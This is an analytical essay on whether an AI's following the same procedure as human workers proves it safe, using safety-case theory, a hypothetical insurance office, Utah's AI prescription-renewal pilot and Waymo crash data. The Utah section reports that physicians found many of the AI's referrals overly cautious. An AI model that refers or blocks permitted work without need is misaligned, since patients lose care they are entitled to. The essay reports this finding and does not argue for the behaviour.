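# When "the AI Follows the Same Procedure as Human Workers" Is a Valid Safety Argument

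## What the argument says and what it assumes

The same-procedure argument is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system taking over a job from people is acceptably safe because it does the job the way human workers safely did it, under the same rules and checks. The argument can come up for any job that already has a rulebook and a track record, such as deciding insurance claims, sorting patients by urgency or removing forbidden posts from a website. How much the argument proves depends on what "the same" covers and on why the human workers were safe.

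In a hypothetical insurance office, 50 clerks each decide about 20 household and motor claims a day, or 1,000 in all. They work from an 80-page manual. A second clerk must sign any payment above $10,000, a supervisor rereads 50 of the day's files, and customers can appeal a refusal. About once in 2,000 claims, the clerks make a seriously wrong decision, such as refusing a valid claim from a family whose house has burned down. The company and its regulator accept that rate. The company now wants to replace all 50 clerks with one large language model, a program that reads and writes text, and give it the manual as its instructions. The managers tell the board that the change is safe because the model will follow the same procedure as the clerks.

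### Safety cases

The board has to decide whether to grant a deployment approval, which permits a system to do real work on stated tasks under stated conditions. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which asks for a system that is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after the accidents of the late 1980s. Regulators in these industries moved from prescribing rules to setting goals, and left operators to show how they met them.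 Habli and colleagues concede that the method lacks robust evidence of its effectiveness and can become a paperwork exercise.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers presume a system is unsafe until someone gives them a convincing argument that it is safe, and that this argument must end in a claim about outcomes. Showing that a developer followed a good process is not enough. The managers' statement to the board, "The model will follow the clerks' procedure", is about process, so they still have to connect it to harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties each case to a deployment setting and a deployment window, and requires a fresh assessment before anyone extends the window. An approval for this year's household and motor claims would therefore not cover life insurance.

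A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes claims as statements about the world that grow more specific further down the case. The top claim for the office might be that the model is acceptably safe for handling household and motor insurance claims. A lower one might be that it makes a seriously wrong decision on no more than one insurance claim in 2,000. Evidence, such as test results, audits or expert opinion, directly supports the lowest claims. Arguments are the inferences that join evidence to claims and lower claims to higher ones.

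### The premises and the step between them

Written out for the office, the same-procedure argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human process was acceptably safe in its setting.
2. The AI process is equivalent to the human process in certain respects.
3. Those respects are what made the human process safe.
4. So the AI process is acceptably safe in that setting.

The company can support premise 1 with its records, provided that somebody looked for errors rather than just waiting for complaints. Premise 2 is too vague to assess until the company names the respects. The conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, which is ambiguous. If it means only that the manual and the checks helped to keep the clerks safe, the conclusion does not follow, because something else may have helped as well. For instance, there were fifty clerks, and one who misread a clause spoiled at most 20 decisions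 a day, whereas a single model that misreads the same clause may spoil every decision the clause affects. For the conclusion to follow, the respects in premise 3 must be sufficient for safety, meaning that anything that shares them with the clerks must be safe in that office, even a system that brings hazards the clerks never posed.

The move to line 4 is a substitution step, which transfers a property, here acceptable safety, from one thing to another because the two are treated as equivalent. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) includes substitution in a small set of standard argument blocks derived from the structure of real cases. Goemans and colleagues use it to infer from a model's failure on a set of hacking exercises that the model is weak at finding real vulnerabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues,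 2025) describes substitution as turning "something measured" into "something useful". Its hypothetical example closely resembles the clerks' case. It argues that no novel cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion of loss within seven days of its detection, so an AI-enabled attack will not do so either.

A substitution step needs a warrant, the stated reason why the step is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, set a strict standard for it. The premise and the supporting side-claim must together entail the conclusion; if they only "strongly suggest" it, then either the step is fallacious or a premise is missing. Let S stand for "the clerks were acceptably safe", C for "the model is acceptably safe" and W for the warrant. The requirement is then

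(S and W) implies C.

For the office, the warrant W has to combine premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is that the model shares certain features with the clerks. Premise 3 is that if the clerks were safe, anything that shares those features is safe in the same setting. In their sentence to the board, the managers stated at most premise 2. Barrett and colleagues want the warrant written down so that reviewers can see where doubts about the step could arise.

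A defeater is a specific doubt that would break a step in the argument if left unanswered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the model turned down more of customers' valid claims than the clerks did. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the office may have counted errors from appeals, although most customers who were wrongly refused never appealed. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the inference. For example, the clerks may have been safe because they knew the local builders and could recognize an inflated estimate, which the manual doesn't mention. Most of the serious objections to the same-procedure argument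 are undercutting defeaters. Under the rule applied in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), until someone investigates a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the case. If the doubt proves right, the company must change the system or the case, or openly accept a small remaining risk.

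Doubts about the premises also add up. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the three premises, and the premises are independent, confidence in all three together is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A more cautious method adds the three 10% doubts together, which leaves 70%. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. Such figures are better for comparing arguments than for measuring safety, but they show why three plausible premises can make a weak case.

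### Four meanings of "same procedure"

Premise 2 can refer to four different things, and the office could have any of them without the others.

The model may have the same written rules as a clerk but receive different inputs. Suppose the company pastes its manual word for word into the model's instructions. A clerk opened the photographs of a burnt kitchen, but the model receives only the text of the claim form, because the software that prepares the files drops images.

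Suppose the company fixes this by giving the model the photographs and having it work through the manual in order, so that it takes the same steps on the same inputs as the clerks. Its decisions can still differ from theirs, because one step is to judge whether a repair estimate is "reasonable", and two readers of the same file can reach different answers.

A third meaning is that the model makes the same decision as the clerks in each case. Suppose the company runs the model on 1,000 old files and finds that it agrees with the clerks on 990. The model may have based those decisions on the size of the claim and the customer's history, without using the surveyor's report. Both methods give the same decisions on those files, but they give different ones when a hailstorm brings in hundreds of large, honest claims. Agreement of 99% can also hide a high error rate. If the model was seriously wrong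 in all ten disagreements, its error rate is at least one in 100, twenty times the clerks' rate.

The last meaning is that the same checks surround the worker: the second signature, the supervisor's rereading, and the appeal. All of these can stay in place while the model decides cases quite differently from the clerks. The model could also match the clerks' decisions on every file while the company dismisses the supervisor to save money. Even a check that formally remains can stop working. If one model provides both signatures on a $12,000 payment, the second signature no longer represents a second opinion. And if the office grows to 10,000 claims a day, the 50 files the supervisor rereads fall from 5% of the total to 0.5%.

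The difference between these meanings matters because a company can easily prove one and rely on another. The managers can show the board that the written rules are the same, but the checks may have kept the clerks safe. Switching between the two meanings is equivocation, a change in the meaning of a key term partway through an argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that laying out claims and evidence neatly does not prevent it.

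### What the manual leaves out

Written rules record only part of what workers do. According to *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026), business procedures are rarely complete enough to automate directly because they rely on the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff. The paper gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. The text leaves unclear whether the threshold is inclusive, where to find the manager's ID and which software to call for the approval. A developer building an AI system to follow the rule therefore has to make decisions that the written procedure for human workers doesn't cover.

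The surroundings of a procedure can matter as much as its wording. *SOP-Bench* (2025) tests AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on written industrial procedures. In one experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same written procedure for labelling video both with only the six tools it needed and with 20 irrelevant tools added. The extra tools cut its success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The size of that drop is specific to one task and one model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

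The clerks do several things the manual doesn't cover. One notices that the same photograph of a cracked windscreen appears in two claims. Another asks a colleague whether a certain garage is honest. A third, told to reject every claim from a flooded village, refuses and telephones the regulator. They also get tired and miss things by late afternoon. Some of this behaviour made the office safer and some made it less safe, so the gap between the manual and the work does not always count against the model. A model does not tire, and with access to all the files it might catch a repeated photograph that fifty people, each seeing a fiftieth of the claims, would miss. The manual is not evidence that the model would be more or less safe than the clerks. The company has to find out which of the clerks' habits its safety depended on, then test whether the model has them or whether something else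 provides the same protection.

### What a clean trial shows

The company might try to settle the matter with a trial. The model decides 250 claims, experts check every one, and they find no serious error. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives the meaning of such a result: if no failure occurs in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The derivation is short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

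(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. Medical researchers use it to plan studies. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

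For the office, n is 250, so the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. At 1,000 claims a day, a system that made no serious errors in the trial could still make up to 12 seriously wrong decisions a day, while the clerks make one every two days. To lower the bound to the clerks' rate of one in 2,000, the company would need 6,000 claims without a serious error.

Even that assumes the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Two hundred and fifty insurance claims from a single hailstorm are closer to one trial repeated many times. The count must also include failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, point out that nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the record has to show N successive successes and no other failures. A company that rewrites the model's instructions after each mistake and reruns the same files until they all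 pass has not met that condition.

Testing alone is impractical when failures must be very rare. For the most serious failures of an airliner, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate at about one in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by tests alone. Certifiers rely instead on prior confidence, which comes from knowing how the system works and how its makers built it. Without that knowledge, a system that has run for n hours with no failure has only about an even chance of running for another n. With 95% prior confidence that the system has no critical faults, the same test supports an expectation of roughly ten times n hours without failure. In the office, the same-procedure argument would supply this prior confidence by using the clerks' long record in place of the knowledge that a short trial cannot provide. The argument's warrant has to establish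 whether that record applies to the model.

There are four views on how much the argument proves. The first is that an AI following the same procedure as human workers is as safe as they are. The second is that results matter and procedure does not. The third accepts the comparison with human workers only under stated conditions, and the fourth is that AI needs its own safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports the fourth view, reporting that the reviewers found the analogy between AI systems and employees weak. The four views disagree about whether AI errors are correlated, whether text the AI reads can change its decision, whether a safe practice stays safe at scale, and whether errors happen faster than they can be corrected.

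## The view that the same procedure gives the same safety

The view most favorable to the same-procedure argument is that the managers of the insurance office have already told the board enough. People who hold it only have to think that a regulator who let the clerks decide claims should let the model decide them on the same terms, even if the clerks weren't especially good.

### The case in its holders' terms

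Society already tolerates a lot of human error. The office's regulator knows that clerks refuse some valid claims and licenses the company anyway, as states license doctors and drivers who will sometimes hurt people. A family whose house burned down loses as much when a clerk wrongly refuses its claim as when a model does. If one serious error in 2,000 claims is tolerable from a clerk, holders of this view see no reason to require a lower error rate from software.

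The rules also reflect experience. Somebody may have added the second signature on large payments after a fraud, and the appeal after a string of refusals that the company could not defend. A developer who wrote the model's safety rules from scratch would replace what the office had learned with untested rules.

The best argument for this view is that holding AI to a stricter standard than people can keep a worse process in place. Suppose the model makes one serious error in 3,000 claims, and the board waits for a model that makes one in 20,000. The office handles about 250,000 claims a year, on which the clerks make about 125 serious errors and the current model would make about 83. Each year of waiting therefore means about 42 more serious errors. But this calculation requires the model's error rate, which can't be determined from the procedure manual.

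### Neutrality in law

Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, has turned this attitude into a principle for legislators and courts. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), he argues for AI legal neutrality, the principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior. It is meant to keep legal rules from favoring either people or machines when both can do the same work, not to give AI systems rights.

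Abbott finds that the law favors machines in some cases and people in others. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker but not on a machine that does the same job, so automation can save money even when the machine is no better. Accident law can favor people. A pedestrian who sues a human driver generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could sue its maker under product liability, which can make a company pay for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. Abbott would judge the machine by the negligence standard once its supplier has shown that it is safer than a reasonable person. If such machines became common, courts might judge human drivers by what the machine would have done.

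Abbott's proposal therefore applies only after someone has produced evidence of safety. The insurance company could cite neutrality to argue about which standard the board should apply to the model, but it would still need separate evidence that the model meets that standard.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make a similar case about government decisions in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They examine whether long-standing legal doctrines allow US agencies to use machine learning to decide individual cases and even to make rules. For due process, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the burden of extra safeguards. An accurate algorithm can do well on that test. Another doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an intelligible principle when it hands over power. Machine learning suits this requirement because its developers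 have to state the objective mathematically. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that agencies can use machine learning comfortably within existing law.

They add that legality is only one criterion for judging such a system. An agency could announce its algorithm properly, publish its objective and hear every appeal, yet run a system that misreads one kind of claim every time. Lawful procedure lets the people affected challenge that mistake, but doesn't make it less likely.

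### Equal choices and equal expected harm

The view also has a mathematical argument behind it, and within its conditions the argument is sound. Number the claims x₁ to xₙ. Let h(x, a) be the harm from taking decision a on claim x, and let p(a | x) be the probability that the clerks take that decision. The clerks' expected total harm is

Σᵢ Σₐ p(a | xᵢ) × h(xᵢ, a).

Now suppose the model decides the same claims, and on each claim it is as likely as the clerks to make each possible decision. Every term in the sum stays the same, so the expected total harm does too. This holds even if the model's errors are correlated, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent.

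If a serious error causes $100,000 of harm and we ignore smaller errors, the clerks' expected harm is $100,000 ÷ 2,000, or $50 a claim, which comes to $50,000 a day. A model with the same probabilities on the same claims has the same expected harm.

These conditions are hard to meet. The probabilities have to match on each claim, so it is not enough for the model to refuse as many claims as the clerks if it refuses different ones. The claims have to stay the same, but they may change if dishonest customers learn what the model overlooks. The same decision also has to do the same harm as before. If the company dismisses the supervisor who used to catch wrong refusals, each wrong refusal does more harm.

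The result constrains the average number of errors but not how they are distributed across days. The clerks make a serious error about every other day. A model that decided every claim correctly except on one day in 2,000, when it got all 1,000 wrong, would have the same average but could do much more harm. Suppose the harm of a day's errors grows with the square of their number, because many wrong refusals at once overwhelm the appeals staff. Clerks who err independently would average about 0.75 units of harm a day. The model would average 1,000² ÷ 2,000, or 500 units, which is more than 600 times as much. The equal-harm result fails here because the day's harm is not the sum of the harms from each claim.

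No one can show that the model's probabilities match the clerks' exactly, either. Suppose that on any claim, the probability of any given set of decisions differs by at most δ. If no decision can do more harm than H, the model's expected harm per claim exceeds the clerks' by at most δ × H. If δ is 1% and H is $100,000, the model's expected harm could be $1,000 higher per claim, an increase of twenty times the clerks' expected harm of $50. A model can therefore imitate people very closely and still be much more dangerous, if it makes the rare, seriously harmful decisions slightly more often.

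### Quantilizers

A limit on ratios protects better against rare harms than a limit on differences. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proved such a limit in *Quantilizers* (2016), which considers an AI that has to do better than people at some measurable goal. If the AI simply picks the action with the highest score, it may choose something bizarre that does damage the score leaves out. Human workers would hardly ever take such an action, so their record provides little evidence of how safe it is.

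A quantilizer stays closer to human behavior. It ranks the actions a person might take by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the human probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely a person is to take each one. When q is 100%, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose only the highest-scoring action a person might take.

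The bound takes two lines to prove. Cutting the list down to a share q and rescaling multiplies the probability of any surviving action by at most 1/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σₐ P(AI takes a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ P(human takes a) × c(a).

The expected harm from the AI is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the human. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm is or how to measure it, so it is useful for harms that a developer has not thought of.

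Suppose the score in the insurance office is the money a decision saves the company. Refusing a valid claim saves a lot, so in the worst case every serious error the clerks might make falls within the share the quantilizer keeps.

| Share kept (q) | Highest expected rate of serious errors | Serious errors a day, on 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 5 |
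| 1% | 1 in 20 | 50 |

Similar arithmetic applies when a language model drafts several answers and the user keeps the one with the best score, which is a common practice. If a model that imitates the clerks drafts ten decisions on a claim, the one the company keeps is at most ten times as likely to be harmful as a single draft. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the clerks'.

Companies usually automate a job because they want it done faster or more cheaply than people do it, so the exact-equality result seldom applies to their plans. Taylor's bound limits how much the improvement can increase harm. But the bound holds only for the true probabilities of human actions, and a developer has only an estimate, which is likely to be least accurate for rare actions. The bound also rises quickly when harm depends on several choices together. For three such choices in a row, with q at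 10% each time, it is 1,000 times the harm from human workers. Like the equal-harm result, it limits the average harm but not the spread.

### Utah's approval of AI prescription renewals

Utah has accepted a similar argument for a medical task. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Doctronic, a telehealth company, asked to have its AI renew prescriptions, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. In its proposal, the company described renewals as a routine that physicians already follow, and pointed out that clinicians often renew a prescription after a standard set of questions, or without any contact with the patient.

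The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. It runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. The program went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). On January 6, the state described the program as the first state-approved one in the country in which an AI legally takes part in prescription renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

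The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI then searches Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent. It asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

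These steps follow what a careful physician would do, but some of the checks around physicians are missing. Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline physicians for relying on the AI when they are only the named prescriber and never deal with the patient. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Utah therefore kept the procedure largely the same in one of the four senses, the steps, but relaxed part of another, the surrounding supervision.

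It replaced them with its own checks. Under the agreement, a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, rather than 250 patients in total.

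The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews for each class would mean 2,250 reviews instead of 250. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or other anti-clotting drugs. If patients were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be renewing one of those five. Even with no failures among all 250 patients, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, as in the office's error-free trial of 250 claims.

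Responsibility for mistakes was unclear at first. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI. The agreement does not require this insurance, although it preserves an injured patient's right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, on the ground that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgment. This applies Abbott's principle of neutrality against the AI's owner, since a physician who exercised the same judgment could not disclaim liability for it.

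### What the agreement figures measured

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study did not test renewals. A patient in urgent care brings a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since a doctor last prescribed the drug. The AI's leading diagnosis also matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits. The diagnoses differed in about 95 visits and the plans in only four, so in at least 91 visits the AI and the clinician agreed on treatment while disagreeing about what was wrong. That may be harmless when two illnesses have the same remedy, but it means that matching plans do not show that the AI and the clinician had the same reasons for them.

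In May 2026, the state published results on renewals from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician then reviewed those. Overall, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

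By those percentages, the AI recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and the first physician questioned about 65 of them. About 22 had neither physician's approval. The AI referred about 280 requests, and physicians thought about 87 of those referrals were overly cautious.

The 97% agreement rate is generous. Second physicians saw only the renewals that a colleague had questioned, so their review could raise the rate but not lower it. Nobody rechecked a renewal that the first physician had approved too readily. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could tell whether the AI had drawn a sensible conclusion from a patient's answers, but they were less able to notice a stomach ulcer that the patient had not mentioned.

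In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. This is about the best support a study of agreement could give the same-procedure argument, but it doesn't show how often the physicians themselves were right. When the first physician questioned a renewal, the second agreed with the AI about two times in three, so physicians reading the same file often disagreed about whether it contained enough information.

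Some direct evidence on harm comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which reported no serious safety incidents about three months after the launch. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most when the AI and its physicians disagreed, although an outside security test had found vulnerabilities. A physician had to authorize every renewal during this period, so this is a record of the AI and a physician working together.

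The figures also describe the AI as it was when it was reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might bring the AI's decisions closer to those of its physicians, who had found many of its referrals unnecessary, but it would also change the probabilities that the reviews had measured. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, has warned of this kind of "scope creep". Vendors can alter a tool substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

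### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. In its letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because each time a practitioner must reassess the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without that review, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, the board's chair, gives the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. He says he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

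The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the safeguards as "designed to replicate the standard of care" and the AI's questions as mirroring human clinical decision-making. It describes the program as "already operating safely at the standard of care" because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. This answered the board's concern about the current phase, but not its larger concern about later phases, in which the AI would act before a physician reviewed its decision.

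Critics had also complained that the AI could not see a patient's full medical record. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied with the same-procedure argument. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors usually lack records from earlier providers. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. The office argued that requiring full records would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". It would also exclude some of the people the program was meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also cited an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed.

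The office then conceded much of what the board had argued. A pharmacist may remember the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the AI has only a text conversation and a dispensing record. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which is what the program treats. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but allow them to decline.

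Its main reason was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposed that patients on three anti-clotting drugs have current laboratory values on file before a release, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. By the office's own account, some of the medicines Utah had approved for renewal needed information that the AI might not have.

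The board compared the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at every refill, while the office also included doctors who hurry through a queue of renewals. The same-procedure argument works only if the AI matches a human process that is itself safe. The careful physician's process is easier to believe safe than the hurried one, but it is harder to believe that the AI matches it. The office acknowledged that hurried renewals contribute to medication errors, so the fact that they are common does not show that they are acceptably safe.

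Mello objected in March that the state planned no independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah has since commissioned one, removed at least one drug from the list and set up a working group with the medical board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

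In early July physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Utah added three more health pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This time the state also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

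## The view that results matter and procedure does not

People who think only results matter accept that an AI may work in a way no person would. They ask for an outcome comparison, which compares the resulting harm or benefit, whatever the procedure. Utah's officials and its medical board argued about whether an AI asks the questions a physician would ask, but people with this view would rather know what happened to the patients. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, took the same position on driverless cars after a study in July 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wanted people to judge the cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than one viral video.

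On this view, the insurance company's board needs to know how often the clerks and the model each do serious harm on the same kind of claims, not whether the model follows the clerks' procedure.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

A study of agreement treats the human decision as the right answer. Four hypothetical claims show what goes wrong when it isn't.

| Insurance claim | Correct decision | Clerk | Model | Agreement study | Outcome comparison |
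|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt kitchen, clearly covered | Pay | Pay | Pay | Match | Both right |
| Burst pipe, covered by a confusing clause | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Match | Both wrong |
| Storm damage, with the proof deep in the file | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Mismatch | Model better |
| Windscreen photograph reused from an old claim | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Mismatch | Clerk better |

The clerk and the model each get two of the four right. The agreement study credits the model for repeating the clerk's mistake about the burst pipe, and marks it down for finding the proof that the clerk missed. If the company trained the model on the clerks' old decisions, the model may have learned many mistakes like the one about the burst pipe.

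How little agreement proves can be worked out. Suppose every claim has two possible decisions, one of them right. If the clerks are wrong on a share e of claims and the model disagrees with them on a share d, the model's own error rate lies between

|e − d| and e + d.

Suppose the clerks are wrong on 5% of claims, counting small errors, and the model disagrees with them on 4%. The model could then be wrong on anything from 1% of claims, if every disagreement corrects a clerk's mistake, to 9%, if every disagreement is a new mistake. With perfect agreement, its error rate would be 5%, so a high agreement score can never show that a system is better than the people it copies. The same is true of the agreement figures from Utah.

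### Waymo's crash record

Driving suits an outcome comparison because a crash usually leaves a record, whoever was driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes *Safety Impact*, a running comparison with human drivers. It covers the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

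| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The improvement varies a lot with the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to 7, and those with cyclists from 65 to 9. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88.

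Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raised the human injury-crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that increase, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

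Waymo's percentages imply only three serious crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is right.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

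*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. It accounts for unreported crashes by narrowing the driverless count rather than raising the human figure. The researchers read the federal reports on driverless-car incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but on only two crashes.

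Such figures depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. They averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo weighted its figure toward the busy streets where its cars drive. That probably explains most of the gap. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than humans by the company's figures and 76% fewer by the institute's, so it is more certain that they have fewer crashes than how many fewer.

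Part of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and there were fewer people to hurt. Airbag deployments are a useful check, since Waymo's cars deploy airbags whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell as much as injury crashes did.

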